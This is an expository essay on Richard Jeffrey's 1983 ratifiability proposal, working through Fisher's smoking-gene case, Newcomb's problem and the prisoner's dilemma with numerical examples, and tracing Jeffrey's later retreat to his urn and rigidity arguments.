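# Richard Jeffrey's ratifiability proposal and the medical Newcomb problems

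## The smoking gene and Jeffrey's theory before 1983

Ratifiability is a test for rational choice that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) proposed in 1983, in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. An act passes if it still looks at least as good as every alternative when the agent supposes that she has finally decided on it. Jeffrey meant the test to repair his own theory of choice, published in the first edition in 1965, which seemed to lead to bad choices when a hidden bodily condition causes both an act and an illness. The act is then a sign of the illness but not a cause of it, so refraining does not improve the agent's health. Philosophers call such a choice a medical Newcomb problem, after a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

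Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what her acts will lead to. In most versions, she scores each possible outcome of an act by how much she values it, weights each score by a probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Jeffrey and his critics disagreed about which probabilities to use.

### Acts as news

In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, acts, states of the world and consequences are separate kinds of thing, and an agent has probabilities only for states. Jeffrey instead built his theory on a single stock of propositions, which the user sorts into acts, states and consequences for the problem at hand, as James M. Joyce explains in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*. "I smoke", "I have a certain gene" and "I get cancer" are all propositions, and to act is to make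 a proposition true. An agent can attach a probability to any proposition, including those about her own acts, and can rank any of them by preference. In *Decision*, a later restatement of the theory, Jeffrey remarks that one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that one cannot affect the weather.

Jeffrey's measure of an act's worth is its desirability: the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent performs the act. In symbols,

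des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(A & S)

Here S runs over any list of states that exclude one another and together cover every case. P(S | A), the probability of S given A, is P(S & A) divided by P(A). *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) quotes the rule from the first page of the 1965 book: "perform an act which has maximum desirability". Philosophers now call this view evidential decision theory, because the act with the highest desirability is the one whose performance would be the best news.

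The formula doesn't refer to causes. A state may be more likely given an act because the act causes it or because some third thing tends to cause both, and the result is the same either way. According to Joyce, Jeffrey counted this among the main virtues of his theory. Savage's rule works only with states that the agent's act cannot influence, so someone has to judge what influences what before calculating. Suppose a smoker believes that cigarettes cause cancer, but reasons that she will either get cancer or not, that in both cases she would rather have smoked, and that she should therefore smoke. She is appealing to dominance, where one act dominates another if it is better in every state. Her argument fails because smoking changes the chance of cancer. Jeffrey discussed this kind of argument in a section of his book titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy". A smoker who goes by desirability avoids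 the mistake without first sorting the states, because her probability of cancer is already higher given smoking. How she divides up the states doesn't matter either, because every division yields the same desirability.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that Jeffrey's system was originally meant to deal with states that are not independent of acts, without using causally loaded concepts. Sobel calls the spirit of such theories Humean, after David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who doubted that we ever perceive a causal tie beyond the regular succession of events. But an agent still has to know which propositions she can make true, and Skyrms observes that identifying them requires a causal judgement.

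### Fisher's hypothesis

In the late 1950s the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher attacked the growing medical consensus that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Fisher (1959) reprinted his letters to the journals in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*. He accepted that smokers get more lung cancer but proposed two other explanations. The early stages of the disease might prompt people to smoke, or a person's genes might influence both the habit and the disease.

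Fisher had some evidence from twins for the second explanation. Among German twins, 12 of 51 identical pairs (24 per cent) differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (52 per cent). A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher answered with British data that included 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, of whom only four differed. The figures support the claim that genes affect smoking, but they do not show that the same genes affect lung cancer. Fisher claimed only that nobody had yet excluded that possibility. Later research established that smoking causes lung cancer. The philosophical problem, however, requires only that the smoker believe Fisher, and Jeffrey thought the case credible and down-to-earth because Fisher had honestly given the hypothesis some credit.

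Jeffrey supplied the figures, in a text where he eventually put the case to a different use. Suppose that one gene comes in two variants, or alleles, a bad one and a good one. The chance of smoking is 0.9 for people with the bad allele and 0.5 for people with the good one. The chance of lung cancer is 0.2 with the bad allele and 0.01 with the good one, whether the person smokes or not. Our smoker does not know which allele she has and puts the probability of the bad one at 0.3. Her payoffs are these:

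| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Continue smoking | 100 | 1 |
| Quit | 95 | 0 |

The payoffs are reconstructed from the three differences in desirability that Jeffrey prints (−1.8, 4.2 and 4.96). These differences determine the payoffs, apart from rounding and the choice of a zero point.

To find her probability of cancer given each act, picture 1,000 people in her position. Of the 300 with the bad allele, 270 smoke and 30 do not. The 700 with the good allele split evenly, 350 and 350. Among the 620 smokers we should expect 0.2 × 270 + 0.01 × 350 = 57.5 cases of cancer, and among the 380 others 0.2 × 30 + 0.01 × 350 = 9.5. So

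P(cancer | smoke) = 57.5 / 620 ≈ 0.093

P(cancer | quit) = 9.5 / 380 = 0.025

The desirability of smoking is therefore about 0.907 × 100 + 0.093 × 1 = 90.8, and that of quitting is about 0.975 × 95 = 92.6, which is 1.8 higher.

Suppose she found out which allele she has. With the bad one, her chance of cancer is 0.2 whatever she does, so the desirability of smoking is 80.2 and that of quitting is 76. With the good one, the figures are 99.01 and 94.05. Smoking is better by 4.2 with the bad allele and by 4.96 with the good one, yet it comes out worse when she does not know which she has. The reversal comes entirely from the weights she gives the two alleles. Of the 620 smokers, 270 (44 per cent) have the bad allele, but only 30 of the 380 non-smokers (8 per cent) do. She therefore gives the bad allele nearly half the weight when she works out the desirability of smoking, but less than a tenth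 when she works out that of quitting.

The allele is said to screen off smoking from cancer. C screens off A from B when, for someone who already knows C, learning A doesn't change the probability of B. If our smoker knew which allele she had, learning that she was going to smoke wouldn't change her probability of cancer. Because she doesn't know, learning that she is going to smoke is bad news, since it raises that probability.

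### The causal theorists' objection

A smoker who believes Fisher thinks that she either already has the bad allele or does not, and that nothing she does can change that. If she quits, she gives up a pleasure in exchange for comforting evidence. A second smoker, who believes the medical consensus, might have the same payoffs and the same two probabilities, 0.093 and 0.025, but for her quitting is sensible. They differ only in what they think causes what. Desirability does not depend on that, so Jeffrey's 1965 rule must give them the same answer. I find it hard to see how adjusting the numbers could help.

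Causal decision theory replaces the weights. On this view one should choose the act expected to bring about the best results, and ignore what the act merely indicates. Sobel traces the idea to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972 and to a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The version that Jeffrey liked best came from Brian Skyrms in 1980. List the hypotheses K about the causal facts that lie outside the agent's control, work out the act's desirability under each, and average with the plain probabilities of the hypotheses:

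U(A) = Σ P(K) × des(A & K)

For Fisher's smoker, the hypotheses are the two alleles, weighted 0.3 and 0.7 for both smoking and quitting. Smoking scores 0.3 × 80.2 + 0.7 × 99.01 = 93.4 and quitting scores 0.3 × 76 + 0.7 × 94.05 = 88.6, so smoking is better by 4.7. The second smoker's hypothesis is that cigarettes cause cancer, and if that is true, quitting lowers her risk.

Nozick's puzzle has the same structure. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has put $1,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in a second, opaque box. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both, and the being put the million there only if it predicted that she would take the opaque box alone. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the probability of finding the million at 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so taking one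 box has a desirability of 900,000 and taking both has a desirability of only 101,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice can't change the contents and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

Opinion on Newcomb's original problem has always been split, and an evidential theorist can accept taking one box. The corresponding response is harder to defend in the medical case. Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that almost everyone thinks it wrong to tell Fisher's smoker to quit.

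### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists replied that the smoker has more evidence than the story allows. The gene would presumably make her smoke by giving her a craving. She can notice whether she has the craving before she acts, and infer from that which allele she probably inherited. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the gene. Suppose that the craving leads her to put the probability of the bad allele at 0.9. Her probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.181, whether she smokes or quits. Smoking is worth 5 points more than quitting without cancer and 1 point more with it, so its advantage is about 4.3. That advantage stays between 4.2 and 4.96 whatever probability she gives the bad allele, so smoking, the act that causal theorists favour, also has the highest desirability.

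Ellery Eells generalized the argument in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) so that it does not require the agent to feel anything like a craving. He assumed that a common cause can move a rational person to act only through her beliefs and desires, by making the act look best given them. If she knows what she believes and desires, she already has all the information about the cause that she could get from her act. Huttegger calls a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle", and it screens off the act from the hidden state just as the craving does.

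In his 1981 paper "The Logic of Decision Defended", Jeffrey held that an agent acts on her credences (degrees of belief) and desirabilities "at the end of deliberation", not on the ones she started with. The figures 0.093 and 0.025 apply to a smoker who has not yet deliberated. In Huttegger's reconstruction, her act is evidence about the hidden state at the outset, but by the end of deliberation she has absorbed that evidence and the two probabilities have converged. Jeffrey's version needs no assumption about how the gene works.

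Both versions assume a lot about the agent. Schwarz doubts that a rational person must know her own desires, since she can choose the act with the highest desirability without knowing that she is doing so. He imagines a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its bearers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. The agent lacks the gene and has only a mild taste for cigarettes, but she cannot tell by introspection which group she belongs to. Refraining would be excellent news for her, so according to evidential decision theory she should still refrain. Schwarz is not entirely sure that the story is coherent, but he sees no flaw in it.

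He also raises a difficulty about the end of deliberation, against a similar argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, and it applies to Jeffrey's version as well. While the smoker is still somewhat unsure what she will do, the news that she will smoke remains somewhat bad. Once she is certain that she will smoke, it is no longer news, but quitting then has probability zero. A probability given quitting would require division by zero, so quitting has no desirability for her to compare with that of smoking.

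Skyrms found that deliberation may stop before the agent reaches a decision. In his model, which Huttegger applies to the two boxes, the agent's probability of an act rises while that act has the higher desirability, and her act provides less evidence as she nears certainty about what she will do. An undecided agent first leans towards taking one box. As she becomes surer of it, the gap between her probability of the million given one box and given two boxes shrinks. When the gap reaches one in a thousand, the two acts are equally desirable. If she leaned any further towards one box, two boxes would look better and she would move back, so she stops just short of deciding to take one box. On the same assumptions, Fisher's smoker would move towards quitting and stop when her probabilities of cancer given smoking and given quitting were about 0.05 apart. Huttegger shows that other plausible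 models of deliberation do lead to taking both boxes, and that conflict with causal decision theory remains only where the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choice.

Sobel also objects that, even if deliberation always removed the misleading evidence, the agent would be sure to choose the right act only where that act dominates, as smoking does in Fisher's case. He notes that Eells wanted a decision theory to serve less sophisticated agents, who do not monitor their own beliefs and desires, and suggests that the same wish may have helped move Jeffrey from defending his rule to amending it. An agent who cannot follow her deliberation to its end can still suppose that she has reached it and evaluate her options on that supposition.

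## The 1983 proposal: choose what you would still endorse after deciding

Jeffrey asks the agent to suppose, for each decision she could reach, that it is her final one. He presents the idea in section 1.7, "Ratifiability", of the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An option is ratifiable if it is at least as desirable as every other option "on the hypothesis that that option will finally be chosen" (page 19). Ratificationism is his name for the doctrine that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones. Sobel quotes a version from page 16 that Jeffrey called romantic: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

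To ratify something is to approve it after someone has settled it. Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, describes the rule as a demand for "decisions that he can ratify once he has made them". The agent applies the test before deciding, though.

### The rule in symbols

Jeffrey stated the rule only informally, as Skyrms and Halpern (2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*) both point out. In the wording Skyrms quotes, the agent judges an act by the "probability matrix" he expects to have once he has decided on that act. A probability matrix is a table of the probabilities of the states given each act. Skyrms's own definition conditions on the act itself, but Sobel's is closer to Jeffrey's text.

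Write A* for the final decision to do A. To suppose A* is to replace every probability P(X) with P(X | A*). The desirability of any act B on that supposition is then

des(B | A*) = Σ P(S | B & A*) × des(B & S)

and A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

des(A | A*) ≥ des(B | A*)

Sobel's own formula averages over possible worlds. The version with states follows Rabinowicz's *Om ratifikationismen* (1985), a Swedish critique of the rule. For simplicity, this version assumes that an outcome's value depends on what the agent does, not on what she decided to do.

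The agent supposes that she has finally decided on A and works out how probable each state would then be. She uses those probabilities to calculate the desirability of every act open to her, including the ones she has supposedly rejected. If none is more desirable than A, then A is ratifiable. She then supposes instead that she has finally decided on B, and repeats the process with new probabilities. She calculates four desirabilities if she has two acts to choose from, and nine if she has three.

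### Why a decision must be able to miscarry

The formula requires an agent to be able to decide on A and then do B. Jeffrey defines a final decision as one the agent will not revise, so changing her mind does not count as deciding on one act and doing another. His examples, on page 18, are a stroke that might prevent a prisoner from carrying out his decision to confess, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal ("truth serum") that might make him confess when he had decided not to. Jeffrey's agent is "nearly certain" that she will do what she has decided to do, but can't be completely certain.

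That small doubt is essential because P(S | B & A*) is a fraction with P(B & A*) as its denominator. If the agent thought a slip from A to B impossible, the denominator would be zero, so B would have no desirability on the supposition of A*. Rabinowicz points out that the decision to do A would then be neither ratifiable nor unratifiable. Schwarz raised the same difficulty about the end of deliberation. Jeffrey avoids it by making the agent certain of her decision instead of her act.

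The size of the doubt makes no difference. A smoker who supposes that she has finally decided to smoke might still give a probability of 0.001 to quitting, and 0.000093 to quitting and getting cancer. Her probability of cancer, given that she quits after deciding to smoke, is then 0.000093 / 0.001 = 0.093. If quitting after that decision were a thousand times less likely, both numbers would shrink by the same factor and the result would still be 0.093.

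It is less clear that an agent could decide on one act and then perform any of the others instead. Rabinowicz asks whether he could make a final decision to stay at home tonight and then, without changing his mind, go to the cinema. A stroke could prevent him from carrying out his decision, but it would not cause him to go to the cinema. The smoker's slips are easier to imagine. She might decide to quit and then light a cigarette out of habit, or decide to carry on smoking and then be kept from cigarettes by a long stay in hospital.

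### Jeffrey's prisoners

Jeffrey's own example in section 1.7 is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two prisoners separately, and each must confess or stay silent without knowing what the other does. The numbers are years in prison with a minus sign, from the point of view of one of them:

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

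Confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does, so it dominates. But the two prisoners are very alike, and each sees his own choice as "a strong clue to the other's". If a prisoner is almost sure that the other will choose as he does, confessing has a desirability of about −4 and staying silent about −1. By the 1965 rule he should stay silent, which Jeffrey considered bad advice. Silence has the higher desirability even if he is less sure, as long as he puts the chance of a match above 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

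If a prisoner supposes that he has finally decided to confess, he will be almost certain that the other has decided to confess too. He can then expect about −4 if he carries out his decision and about −10 if he slips and stays silent, so confessing is ratifiable. If he supposes instead that he has finally decided to stay silent, he will be almost certain that the other will stay silent too. He can then expect about −1 if he carries out his decision and about 0 if he slips and confesses, so silence is not ratifiable.

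Under the 1965 rule, a prisoner compares −4, for a world in which both prisoners confess, with −1, for one in which both keep quiet. In the ratifiability test, he instead holds fixed his supposed decision, and therefore his opinion of what the other prisoner will do, and varies only his own act.

### What the decision has to screen off

The example works only because Jeffrey adds a condition. Once a prisoner has supposed a decision, he must regard what he then does as "predictively irrelevant to the other's" performance. In symbols, for every state S and all acts A and B,

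P(S | B & A*) = P(S | A*)

This is screening off again, with the decision in the role that the allele had in Fisher's case. Once an agent knows her final decision, learning what she actually does must not change the probability of any state she cannot influence. Rabinowicz separates this assumption from the rest of the proposal and gives Jeffrey's reason for it. A decision is usually as reliable a sign of the hidden state as the act that follows, so by the time she acts she already has the evidence that the act would give her.

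Rabinowicz believes that in 1965 Jeffrey made the simpler assumption that an agent who is sure an act cannot influence a state will treat the two as probabilistically independent, so that P(S | A) = P(S). Fisher's smoker is a counterexample. The 1983 assumption requires independence only once the agent supposes that she has made a particular decision.

If the assumption holds and the states are beyond the agent's influence, then for each decision A* she supposes, she gives the states the same weights, P(S | A*), in evaluating every act. As Rabinowicz notes, the rule will therefore always favour a dominant act where there is one, since that act is better in every state. In Newcomb's problem, with the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 used earlier, an agent who supposes that she has decided on one box expects $900,000 from one box and $901,000 from two. If she supposes that she has decided on two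 boxes, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000, so only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

The assumption can fail even when a decision is excellent evidence about the state, because a slip might be rare and still be very informative when it happens. In a variant that Bas van Fraassen suggested to Jeffrey, the assumption fails because whatever makes one prisoner slip is likely to make the other slip too. Rabinowicz reports that Jeffrey accepted the point and restricted his rule to cases where the decision screens off the act.

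### Fisher's smoker and her neighbour

The smoker's desirabilities of 90.8 for smoking and 92.6 for quitting come from figures Jeffrey gave for Fisher's smoking problem in *Chapter 4* of a later draft. He did not use those figures there to test ratifiability, so the following calculation is not his. It assumes that the gene affects smoking by affecting what people decide, and that people rarely fail to act on their decisions, for reasons unrelated to the gene. A decision to smoke is then about as bad a sign as smoking itself.

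Suppose that she has finally decided to smoke. Her probability of cancer is then 0.093, whether she goes on to smoke or slips into quitting. At any fixed probability of cancer b, smoking is better than quitting by 5 − 4b, which here is about 4.6. If she has instead finally decided to quit, her probability of cancer is 0.025 whatever she then does, and smoking is better by 4.9. Since smoking is better after either decision, only smoking is ratifiable.

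By the 1965 rule, the second smoker, who accepts the medical consensus, had to get the same advice as Fisher's. But she believes that the smoke does the damage, not the decision. Even if she had finally decided to smoke, a slip into quitting would protect her, so her probability of cancer goes with her act and not with her decision. The results for both are:

| Smoker's belief | Supposed decision | Smoking | Quitting |
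|---|---|---|---|
| A gene causes both | Smoke | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| A gene causes both | Quit | 97.5 | 92.6 |
| Cigarettes cause cancer | Smoke | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| Cigarettes cause cancer | Quit | 90.8 | 92.6 |

For the second smoker, only quitting is ratifiable. The proposal's main achievement is that it gives the two women different advice without using the word "cause" in the rule. Their beliefs about causes are reflected in what each would expect if she chose one act but performed the other, which the 1965 rule ignored. The result also fits Jeffrey's remark in his preface that the new rule agrees with the old one "in ordinary cases", where acts matter because of what they bring about.

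The verdict for Fisher's smoker doesn't require perfect screening off. Suppose that slipping into quitting after deciding to smoke would be mildly good news about her genes. Smoking would remain ratifiable unless that news lowered her probability of cancer from 0.093 to below 0.044. Quitting would remain unratifiable unless slipping into smoking after deciding to quit raised the probability from 0.025 to above about 0.074. If all the evidence about her genes came from the act and none from the decision, the first two rows of the table would look like the last two, and the advice would again be to quit.

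Causal decision theory also favours smoking, but by a different calculation. A causal theorist uses the smoker's present probability of cancer, which is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067, and finds that smoking leads by 4.7. Jeffrey's rule instead uses the probabilities the smoker would have after deciding, 0.093 or 0.025. The choice of probabilities affects only the size of the lead here, but it could affect which act comes out ahead in cases where no act dominates.

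### A new rule with one new ingredient

Supporters of the tickle defence keep the 1965 rule and argue that smoking has a higher desirability than quitting. Under the 1983 rule, the smoker should smoke even if smoking has a desirability of 90.8 and quitting has one of 92.6, because she no longer chooses by comparing those two numbers. Sobel therefore classes ratificationism as a revision of Jeffrey's theory rather than a defence of it.

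The revised rule also requires less self-knowledge. Schwarz's smoker cannot tell by introspection whether she has the dangerous desire, but she can still suppose that she has decided to smoke and ask whether actually smoking would then be further evidence about her genes. If the desire influences her smoking only through her decision, the act would add no further evidence, and smoking is the ratifiable act for her too.

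Sobel calls the revision relatively conservative. It adds a single primitive, or undefined notion, which is that of a decision as distinct from an act and prior to it. It doesn't use the notions Jeffrey most wanted to avoid, such as causal conditionals of the form "if I were to quit, I would stay healthy". The second edition still has a section titled "Our Theory Is Noncausal". On page 84, Rabinowicz also found the old claim that an act's value as news coincides with the value of its expected effects. Jeffrey no longer believed this by then, and Rabinowicz guesses that he overlooked the passage.

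### When more than one act passes, or none does

For Fisher's smoker and for the prisoners, exactly one act is ratifiable, so the test settles the choice. In other problems, several acts may pass. Rabinowicz takes ratifiability to be both necessary and sufficient for a correct choice, which would make all of them acceptable. Joyce, in *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, describes a two-stage procedure in which the agent first discards every unratifiable act and then maximizes expected utility among the rest. In Jeffrey's theory, that presumably means choosing the remaining act with the highest desirability.

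Rabinowicz's and Joyce's readings differ in a case that Skyrms uses for another purpose. A benevolent demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged a reward for that act alone, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is sure that the prediction is correct. If she supposes that she has decided on the first act, she expects that act to get her the reward and that the second would get her nothing. If she supposes that she has decided on the second, she expects the reverse, so both acts are ratifiable. On Rabinowicz's reading she may choose either, but on Joyce's she should choose the second, because its desirability is 2 and the first act's is only 1.

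The second stage brings back the kind of comparison that caused the original problem. Skyrms supposes that the agent is currently 90 per cent sure that the demon predicted the first act. A causal theorist would then value the first act at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, and choose the first. The two-stage procedure doesn't cause this problem in Fisher's case, because the first stage has already removed quitting.

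There may also be no ratifiable act. Halpern describes a very accurate predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he expects the agent not to choose. Whichever box she supposes she has decided on, the other looks better. Unless she can leave the choice to a randomizing device, neither box is ratifiable and Jeffrey's rule gives her no guidance. Jeffrey guessed that this would happen only to agents whose beliefs or preferences were in some way pathological, but Rabinowicz could not see why he thought so.

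## Jeffrey's retreat, from 1983 to 2004

Jeffrey had stopped regarding ratifiability as a complete solution before the second edition went to press. In the preface he writes that the new rule gives the right answer in "many (alas! not all) of the bothersome cases", where agents see their decisions as mere symptoms of things they would like to promote or prevent. Sobel believes that Jeffrey still trusted the rule in 1981, had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the book, and added the words in brackets at the last moment. The reason was a variant of the prisoner's dilemma that van Fraassen had suggested to him, which Jeffrey describes on page 20.

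### Prisoners who slip together

In this variant, a prisoner who slips has reason to think that the other has slipped too. If he decides to confess and does so, he still expects about −4. If he slips and stays silent instead, the other has probably slipped into silence as well, so he expects about −1 rather than −10. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable. If he decides to stay silent and does so, he still expects about −1. If he slips and confesses instead, the other will probably confess too, so he expects about −4 rather than 0. Silence is therefore ratifiable, although confessing still dominates and Jeffrey was still sure that confessing was the right choice.

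The slips don't have to match perfectly. With these payoffs, silence is ratifiable if a prisoner who slips into confessing thinks the chance that the other has also slipped is above 1/4. Confessing is no longer ratifiable if a prisoner who slips into silence thinks the chance that the other has also slipped is above 2/3. If both chances are 1/2, both acts are ratifiable, and a prisoner who then picks the more desirable one stays silent.

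Jeffrey called this version more plausible than his own, but Sobel doubts that it is. A change of mind is not a slip, so the shared influence has to be something like a stroke, and a prisoner has no reason to think that he will have a stroke if and only if the other prisoner does. Sobel still thinks the variant counts against the rule, because it is possible and the rule gives the wrong answer in it.

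### A gene that also causes relapses

Shared slips are more plausible when a gene causes them. The following medical version uses Jeffrey's figures for Fisher's smoker, but neither Jeffrey nor van Fraassen proposed it.

Of 1,000 people in her position, 380 decide to quit, and 30 of those have the bad allele. Suppose that the gene affects relapses as well as decisions, so that among people who finally decide to quit, 9 in 1,000 with the bad allele smoke anyway, compared with 1 in 1,000 with the good one. Relapses are so rare that she can be nearly certain of carrying out her decision. But if she does relapse, the probability that she has the bad allele rises from 8 per cent to 44 per cent, and her probability of cancer from 0.025 to 0.093. Once she has decided to quit, quitting has a desirability of 92.6 and smoking 90.8, so quitting is ratifiable. With these figures, it becomes ratifiable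 once the bad allele makes a relapse about six times as likely.

Whether smoking is also ratifiable depends on the opposite slip, in which she decides to smoke but quits. If only something unrelated to her genes, such as a long stay in hospital, could cause that slip, both acts are ratifiable, and she quits if she chooses the more desirable one. If people with the good allele are also nine times as likely to slip into quitting, her probability of cancer after that slip is 0.025, and only quitting is ratifiable. All four desirabilities are then the same as for the smoker who believes that cigarettes cause cancer. Both women again get the same advice, which is the fault Jeffrey had introduced the rule to correct.

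Sobel's doubt has less force here, since relapses are common and a gene for craving could easily cause them. It still has some force, because many people who relapse have changed their minds, whereas the example requires the smoker to light the cigarette while her decision to quit still stands.

Joyce argued in 2007 that Jeffrey's worries about ratificationism were not compelling, but also that valid arguments from ratifiability tacitly presuppose causal decision theory. The relapse case suggests how the two claims might fit together. One could protect the rule by telling the smoker to ignore anything that a slip would reveal about her genes, since slipping does not alter them. She would then get the right advice, but only because she had first judged what her act can influence, a judgement Jeffrey had hoped to do without.

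### The urn

In *How to Probabilize a Newcomb Problem* (1988), Jeffrey instead recast ratifiability in terms of how an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates. He revisited the model in a chapter on his Princeton website. The chapter is undated, but its latest reference is from 1993.

The agent's choice and the being's prediction in Newcomb's problem can be treated as two independent draws from the same urn. The urn holds tickets marked "1" (take one box) and "2" (take both) in an unknown proportion, and at first the agent considers every proportion equally likely. Her draw is evidence about the contents of the urn, and so about the other draw. The probability that the being predicted two boxes is 2/3 if she takes both and 1/3 if she takes one. The desirability of taking one box is therefore about $667,000, and of taking both, about $334,000.

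As she deliberates, her opinion of the urn shifts towards one end. Jeffrey represents this with a number t that grows with time. If she is moving towards two boxes, her probability density for the proportion x of "2" tickets is (t + 1)xᵗ, which is also the density she would have after watching t tickets come out of the urn, all marked "2". Integrating gives

P(predicted two | takes two) = (t + 2)/(t + 3)

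P(predicted two | takes one) = (t + 1)/(t + 3)

The gap between them is 1/(t + 3). Taking one box is more desirable only while the gap is more than 0.001, because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. At t = 997 the gap is 0.001 and each act is worth $2,000. After that, taking both boxes is more desirable. The result is the same if she is moving towards one box, except that each act is worth $999,000 at t = 997. Jeffrey adds that if t counts thousandths of a minute, the agent will prefer both boxes after about a minute's thought.

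Jeffrey's 1983 proposal required the agent to suppose that she had decided and then imagine failing to act on the decision. In the urn model she only has to get close enough to certainty, so Jeffrey no longer needs to invoke strokes and truth serum. But the model does not explain why she keeps moving. In Skyrms's model she would stop when the gap reached one in a thousand.

The model also assumes that the prediction is fallible. If the agent is certain that choice and prediction will match, the urn must contain tickets of only one kind. The gap then stays at 1, and taking one box looks better up to the moment of decision. Jeffrey found it very hard to accept such certainty as a real possibility.

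### Probabilities that change during deliberation

In the urn model, Jeffrey still treated Newcomb's problem as a decision. His reason for giving that up came from a question about causes in *Probability Kinematics and Causality* (Jeffrey 1993), which features of a person's probabilities show that she thinks one thing promotes another, rather than that the second promotes the first or a third promotes both. Correlation can't show this because it is symmetrical. If smoking raises the probability of cancer, cancer also raises the probability of smoking.

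The answer in Jeffrey's web chapter, which he shares with the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, is that one has to watch how the probabilities change. If a person regards A as a cause of B, her probability of B given A, and of B given not-A, will stay the same while her probability of A goes up and down. Jeffrey calls this constancy "rigidity". The smoker who accepts the medical consensus puts her chance of cancer at 0.093 if she smokes and 0.025 if she quits, and these numbers stay the same however likely she thinks it is that she will smoke. For Fisher's smoker, only the probabilities given each allele are rigid. The other figures in this table, worked out from Jeffrey's formulas, move with her opinion of her genes:

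| Probability of bad allele | Probability of smoking | Cancer, if she smokes | Cancer, if she quits | Lead of smoking in desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 4.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.093 | 0.025 | −1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.149 | 0.054 | −4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.189 | 0.132 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 4.2 |

Quitting is more desirable while her probability of having the bad allele is between about 0.2 and 0.93, and smoking is more desirable outside that range, so the 1965 rule gives her no settled advice.

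Jeffrey concluded that the problem was at fault, not his decision rule. He argued that in a genuine decision the probabilities of outcomes given acts are constant, so the desirability of each act is also constant and adequately measures its worth. Newcomb problems lack this feature, so he excluded them as bogus. This allowed him to return to his 1965 rule without ratifiability or causal decision theory.

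Jeffrey applied the same argument to the prisoners. Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1983 that two equally rational prisoners should both stay silent, since the same reasoning will lead them to the same answer. Jeffrey compared them to two bright children who do the same sum separately and expect to agree before either knows the result. He objected that while one prisoner is making up her mind, the probability that the other will stay silent if she does is not constant. He did not conclude, as causal theorists do, that she should confess. In his view she is unaware of what is already moving her, rather than undecided between two acts.

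### Too much information

Jeffrey had another reason for calling Newcomb problems ill-posed. He thought they specify so much about the correlation between act and state that they already fix how likely the agent is to perform the act.

Let A be smoking and B be cancer. The probability of both together is P(B | A) × P(A), and it is also P(A | B) × P(B). In the same way, the probability of cancer without smoking is both P(B | not-A) × P(not-A) and P(not-A | B) × P(B). Dividing the first pair by the second removes P(B), and rearranging gives the odds that she will smoke:

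P(A) / P(not-A) = [P(A | B) × P(B | not-A)] / [P(not-A | B) × P(B | A)]

In Fisher's case we expect 67 cancers among 1,000 people, 57.5 of them in smokers and 9.5 in non-smokers. P(A | B) is therefore 0.858 and P(not-A | B) is 0.142. The formula gives (0.858 × 0.025) / (0.142 × 0.0927) ≈ 1.63, or 0.62 to 0.38, the same ratio of smokers to non-smokers as in the original figures. Jeffrey suggests that someone who knows all these numbers has nothing left to decide. In ordinary problems we know only the probabilities of the outcomes given the acts. The reverse probabilities, such as the share of cancer patients who smoke, are not stated and change as the agent deliberates.

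This seems to me the weaker of his two reasons. Nobody needs the reverse probabilities to calculate desirability, so the story can leave them out. It also doesn't matter if the smoker starts with a probability of 0.62 that she will smoke. Jeffrey's theory had always let agents assign probabilities to their own acts, and hers can rise from there to near 1. The formula causes trouble only if all the numbers have to stay fixed until she acts, so we are back to the question of whether they are constant.

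Some philosophers object to any such starting probability. Liu and Price trace this objection to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, on whose view an agent cannot coherently have probabilities for the acts she is deliberating about. Levi summed this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Liu and Price defend the view by an analogy with belief. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I think about the weather and not about my state of mind. Joyce and Rabinowicz are among those who consider the case for the view weak or the view plainly false. Jeffrey can't have held it, since in his account the probabilities of acts change throughout deliberation.

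### A choice already made

According to Jeffrey, when Fisher's smoker wonders whether to quit, she is "trying to discover" how her mind "is already made up". Her genes fix the odds that she will smoke at 9 to 1 if she has the bad allele and at even if she has the good one. She can't choose between these two gambles, because she inherited one of them. She also can't choose to make smoking or quitting nearly certain, since neither gamble allows it. Jeffrey thinks that people who have "quit" several times will recognize her position.

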